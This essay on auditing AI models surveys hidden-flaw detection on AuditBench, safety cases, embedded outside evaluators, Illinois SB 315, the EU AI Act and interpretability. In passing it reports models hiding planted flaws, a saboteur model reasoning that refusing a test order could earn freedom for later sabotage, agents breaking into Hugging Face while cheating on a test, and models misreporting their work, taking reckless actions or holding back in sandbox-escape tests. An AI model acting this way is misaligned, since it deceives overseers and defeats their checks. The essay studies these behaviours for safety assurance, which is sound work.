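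Assuming no false alarms is also generous. If the auditor wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would flag 180 of them, alongside the 58 with real flaws. About three-quarters of the alarms would be false, and a model that passed the audit would still have a 5.5% chance of being flawed.

Repeating the audit helps only if different runs miss different flaws. If every run had an independent 58% chance of finding any flaw, two clean runs would reduce the risk to 1.9%. But if the auditor always finds some kinds of flaw and never finds others, a second run adds nothing. For some behaviours, AuditBench's agent was closer to this second case. Using only chat, it reliably spotted flattery but rarely noticed the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers. A second audit should therefore probably use a different method. Some flaws might remain hidden however many methods are used, because a model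 can in theory contain behaviour that no efficient inspection finds.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

These detection rates come from flaws that researchers planted, and flaws that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow extra training changes a small, recognisable part of what a model represents, while a natural flaw may be more spread out. Planting a flaw can also leave clues, such as the invented users from Anthropic.

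Some planted flaws are also poor imitations of natural ones. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested seven AuditBench models based on a smaller Qwen model. They had first filtered out models that didn't show their planted behaviour clearly enough. The main Llama models passed a similar check by AuditBench's developers, but Prasanna and colleagues found that those with the stronger concealment training showed their behaviours in unnatural and sometimes incoherent ways.

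AuditBench also contained a flaw that its developers had introduced by accident. They scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unintended behaviour and found that, in a fifth of them, some models didn't stop at the end of their replies but went on to write the user's next message. They traced this to a bug in the data for the stronger concealment training, then retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. This flaw is a better example of a natural flaw than the deliberately planted ones, and a general search found it, but it was also very common.

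Kane and colleagues tested their method on two natural flaws. Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress in some long conversations, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. They trained each model on examples of the suspected behaviour while letting only a small random share of the adjustable parameters change. A model that already has the tendency should learn it more easily. With 5% of those parameters, Qwen reached 64% of its full-training score for false claims about running code. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in it. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour but must name it, so the method is better for checking suspicions than for finding unexpected behaviours.

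A capable model with aims of its own might also recognise an audit and behave well until it ended. One of Anthropic's saboteurs showed signs of this. Before refusing an order to release another model without authorisation, it wrote that the order might be a test and that refusing could earn it more freedom for later sabotage. However, the auditor could read this reasoning.

Prasanna and colleagues propose auditing a "student" of the suspect model, made by training an earlier version of the model on the suspect's answers to ordinary questions. They hope the student will pick up the flaw more readily than the habit of hiding it. When the suspects were document-trained AuditBench models with the weaker concealment training, students confessed under direct questioning up to 65% of the time, compared with 22% for the originals. A blind auditor given three answers identified at least the topic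 of the behaviour in 78% of attempts with students and 38% with the originals. When the suspects had the stronger concealment training, students confessed at most 7% of the time. None of these models hides its behaviour by recognising an audit, and Prasanna and colleagues say that no existing test model reliably evades audits this way.

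## What assurance do developers, outside reviewers and regulators rely on today?

A clean audit makes a hidden flaw in a model less likely but doesn't rule one out, so a developer deciding whether to train or release a model has to weigh the audit alongside other evidence. Developers can set out that evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

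A safety case breaks one main claim into sub-claims. Each sub-claim needs evidence and a named owner, who answers for it and decides whether the evidence still holds when the model, the tests or the servers change.

### A safety case for code

Suppose a company wants a model to write code for its own systems. "This model does not sabotage code" covers every version of the model and every use of it, so the company narrows the claim: "Over the next six months, the current version will not put a deliberate fault into our live systems." The case might look like this:

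| Sub-claim | Evidence | What the evidence rests on | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward sabotage | Staff reviewed the training tasks and the programs that grade them | Training records | Ruth |
| The model does not sabotage code when it has the chance | No sabotage in 10,000 test tasks | Behaviour | Karl |
| The model does not behave well only because it recognises tests | Still no sabotage when researchers suppressed the activations that represent being tested | Internals | Mei |
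| Reviewers would catch a sabotaged change | They caught 190 of 200 faults that engineers planted | Behaviour (of the reviewers) | Owen |
| The running model is the tested one | File fingerprints match and replayed answers agree | Weights file and behaviour | Joan |

Only Mei's sub-claim uses evidence from the model's internals, and it isn't directly about sabotage. It supports Karl's evidence, because 10,000 tests without sabotage are weak evidence if the model could detect that they were tests. Mei's evidence also has a weakness, because sabotage would stay at zero even if she suppressed the wrong activations. She should first show that the method works on a model known to behave differently when tested.

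The numbers don't support the main claim yet. By the 3/n rule, Karl can say with 95% confidence that the model sabotages fewer than 3 tasks in 10,000. Owen's reviewers miss about 5% of faults. Together these allow a rate of

0.0003 × 0.05 = 0.000015

or about 1 in 67,000. If the model does a million tasks in six months, 15 sabotaged changes could reach live systems. The multiplication also assumes that the model's faults would be as easy to spot as the engineers' faults, and a model that wanted to do damage would presumably pick ones that weren't. The company can run more tests or make a weaker claim, but at least it now knows which of the two it needs.

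### What OpenAI asks for before training

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration. It doubts that anyone can yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

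Much of the evidence OpenAI wants concerns process and behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should check training tasks for exploitable faults, track whether models recognise tests, attack their own sandboxes (the sealed environments where models run) and store agents' records where nobody can edit them. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, since the model might otherwise learn to write reasoning that gets past the monitors. None of this requires tracing a computation through the network. The guidelines cover only training, so they would not apply to the coding example above.

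The review procedure is stricter than the evidence. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account of OpenAI's training safety guidelines, says that a second person looks for holes in the finished case, writes a dissent and separately estimates the risk. The training team has to respond, and the case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the claims.

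The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks adopting the whole list would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. But in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he doubts that the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about enumerating risks. That worry seems justified, because a list of known hazards, like a review divided by behaviour, misses whatever nobody thought to include.

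That month, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in internal tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

### Evidence from internals in system cards

Developers publish a system card with each major model to report how they tested it. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic bases its overall alignment verdict on behavioural tests and examines model internals to interpret one of the problems. Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

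This is useful because clearer instructions might fix an honest misunderstanding but probably not a knowing violation. But the finding depends on researchers having labelled the relevant activations correctly, and they were interpreting a kind of misconduct they could already see.

For the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic used the model's internals to check its behavioural tests. According to AllThings.How's summary of the card, fewer than 1% of transcripts in the main behavioural audit mentioned being evaluated. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, much as Mei did, deceptive behaviour rose, and by more than in earlier models. Some of the model's good behaviour may therefore have depended on those representations, although suppressing activations can also disturb a model in other ways. Anthropic said the finding needed more work and released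 the model without fully resolving the matter.

OpenAI relies heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that monitoring works best when a model spells out its intentions there, such as an intention to cheat. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that such monitoring misses any reasoning that never appears in the text. The method a model writes down can also differ from the one it uses. In a harmless example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, but the traced paths worked differently.

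### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitors and procedures, which an outsider can't examine by testing the model alone.

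In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute.

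It is less clear how much METR can learn about how the models are built. That article lists model architecture as off limits, along with customer data and legally privileged material. A shorter version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, says only "certain model architecture details" can be redacted. The difference is important for white-box work, because nobody can trace a computation without knowing how the layers connect.

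Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. One of them, Accenture, also has a commercial partnership with the company, and Anthropic will pay for its evaluations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against this kind of arrangement.

OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

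| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well the monitors work |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training |

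Only Goodfire's assignment centres on internals. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The public will therefore get most of its independent evidence from behaviour and records.

Apollo Research's work comes closest to checking a safety case. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. Six Apollo staff will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim supports the two before it, because tests and logs that show no subversion would be much weaker evidence if a model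 could plan it without leaving a trace.

Apollo will see relevant code, training data and results, and can question intermediate versions of the models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

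Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), considers the four organisations good choices and the work valuable, but agrees that the terms don't meet the pledge.

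### What the law asks auditors to examine

All of these arrangements are voluntary, but a 2026 law, SB 315, makes Illinois the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will be annual and begin in 2028 at the earliest. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety. Wilson Sonsini adds that developers must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they have published.

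The audit mainly examines the company's conduct. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says an auditor evaluates whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, how good its internal controls and governance are, and where it has materially departed from the requirements. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits more broadly, as examining model risks and mitigations. On Cooley's narrower reading, an auditor could probably complete the audit without examining any of the model's activations, unless the developer's own safety framework relied on such evidence. A developer could also pass by fully following a weak framework.

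The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate the models themselves, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and to reduce the serious risks they find. It does not require an outside audit, but the European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also request access to the model through technical means, including source code.

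The Act comes closer to covering a model's internals in its rules for high-risk systems, some of which need approval from an outside body. Once those rules apply, that body can ask for the trained model and its parameters, but only if all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. The Act does not require anyone to explain what the parameters do.

### How aviation treats learned components

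In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models and cited the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, as an example (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). But aviation regulators also find neural networks difficult to certify. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, developers of the most critical programs trace their code back to written requirements and show that their tests exercise every condition in the code. With a neural network, they can do this for the short program that carries out the arithmetic, but they can't trace a particular weight's value of 0.5, rather than 0.6, to any requirement.

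The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning replaces part of that tracing with "learning assurance". A manufacturer defines the conditions in which the component will operate, then shows that the training and test data cover them. It tests the trained network on separate data, converts it to run on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again. The second verification checks that the running system matches the reviewed one, which users of language models mostly have to take on trust.

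Engineers can also run a conventional program alongside the network, to take over if the network's output would leave a safe range. Only the smaller program then needs the strictest checking, as with the seL4 kernel and its unverified copies of Linux.

Listing the conditions a component must handle and having a conventional program enforce a safe range works for components with a narrow job. Developers can list the altitudes, lighting and weather that a runway-finding camera system has to cope with, but they can't write an equivalent list for a chatbot and would struggle to define its safe range.

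### When several checks share a blind spot

OpenAI describes its own approach as defence in depth, with several layers of protection so that if one fails, another can prevent or limit the harm. The reasoning is sound as long as the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three checks misses 20% of flaws. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

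or 0.8%. If all three miss the same flaws, it is 20%, and the second and third checks have added nothing except confidence.

Checks whose blind spots only partly overlap can still miss far more flaws together than independent checks would. Suppose 10% of flaws are undetectable by any of three checks, and each check independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each check then misses 20% of flaws overall. Together they miss about 10.1%, nearly thirteen times the 0.8% that three fully independent checks, each missing 20%, would miss.

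Current checks are likely to share blind spots. A model that recognises tests may behave well in the developer's tests, in automated attacks and in an outside audit. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluators in that card come largely from the same model family as the model they judge, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. OpenAI tests its sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. This is a demanding test if the models do their best, but a model that held back would make both the sandbox and the test look better than they are.

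Developers can partly measure how often two checks miss the same flaws by planting flaws and comparing which ones each check misses. If each check misses 20 of 100 planted flaws and the misses are independent, about 4 flaws will get past both. If 16 get past both, the second check has caught only 4 of the 20 that the first one missed. The overlap may be larger or smaller for flaws that were not planted.

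A mediocre check can be worth having if it catches flaws that other checks miss. If every behavioural test misses the same 20% of flaws, a white-box tool that finds a quarter of those would cut the share missed to 15%. This is arguably the best practical case for examining models' internals today. But the benefit still has to be shown for the flaws that matter, and on AuditBench's hardest models the white-box tools added almost nothing.

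### How much is tracing worth?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued that extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be unacceptable for people not to understand how it works. He wanted something like a brain scan for models that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This is a more modest goal than proving that a model has no problems, but the audit results so far suggest that even this is some way off.

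Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied the next month, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that the effort was probably aimed at the wrong level. They doubted that anyone could compress the workings of a model that can fill terabytes into an explanation one person could understand. People understand other complex systems, such as the weather, through large-scale patterns rather than by following each molecule. They also pointed to a decade of methods that had attracted excitement and then disappointed. They preferred to study and control representations spread across many neurons.

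The objection about compression is a strong reason to doubt that a person will understand a whole model. It is a weaker reason to doubt verification, since the seL4 team completed its proof even though nobody on the team could keep all of it in mind. The Alignment Research Center, for example, wants explanations that only an algorithm has to read. But nobody has produced an explanation of a large language model comparable to seL4's proof.

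Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once pursued much more complete explanations. During 2025 it found that simple classifiers trained on activations were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it would focus on concrete safety problems where it could measure progress, and try the simplest method first. This approach favours work such as suppressing a model's awareness of tests, because that needs only one useful fact about the model's internals.

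Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, defended the goal of full understanding the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared it with debugging a program. Printing out a few values at a time reveals a little with each attempt and may mislead the programmer, while stepping through the program often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. He thinks full understanding matters most when competing explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they would if a model were only pretending to share its developers' aims.

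Whether Gao or Nanda is right depends largely on what dangerous flaws look like inside a model. If they usually involve something simple that a classifier can detect, such as a representation of being tested, partial tools could catch many of them. If they arise from ordinary parts in an unusual combination, there may be no single signal to look for, and reviewers would need something much closer to the full account of the network that Gao wants. His approach is also slow, and sparse models are too expensive to help a company that has to decide about a release next month.
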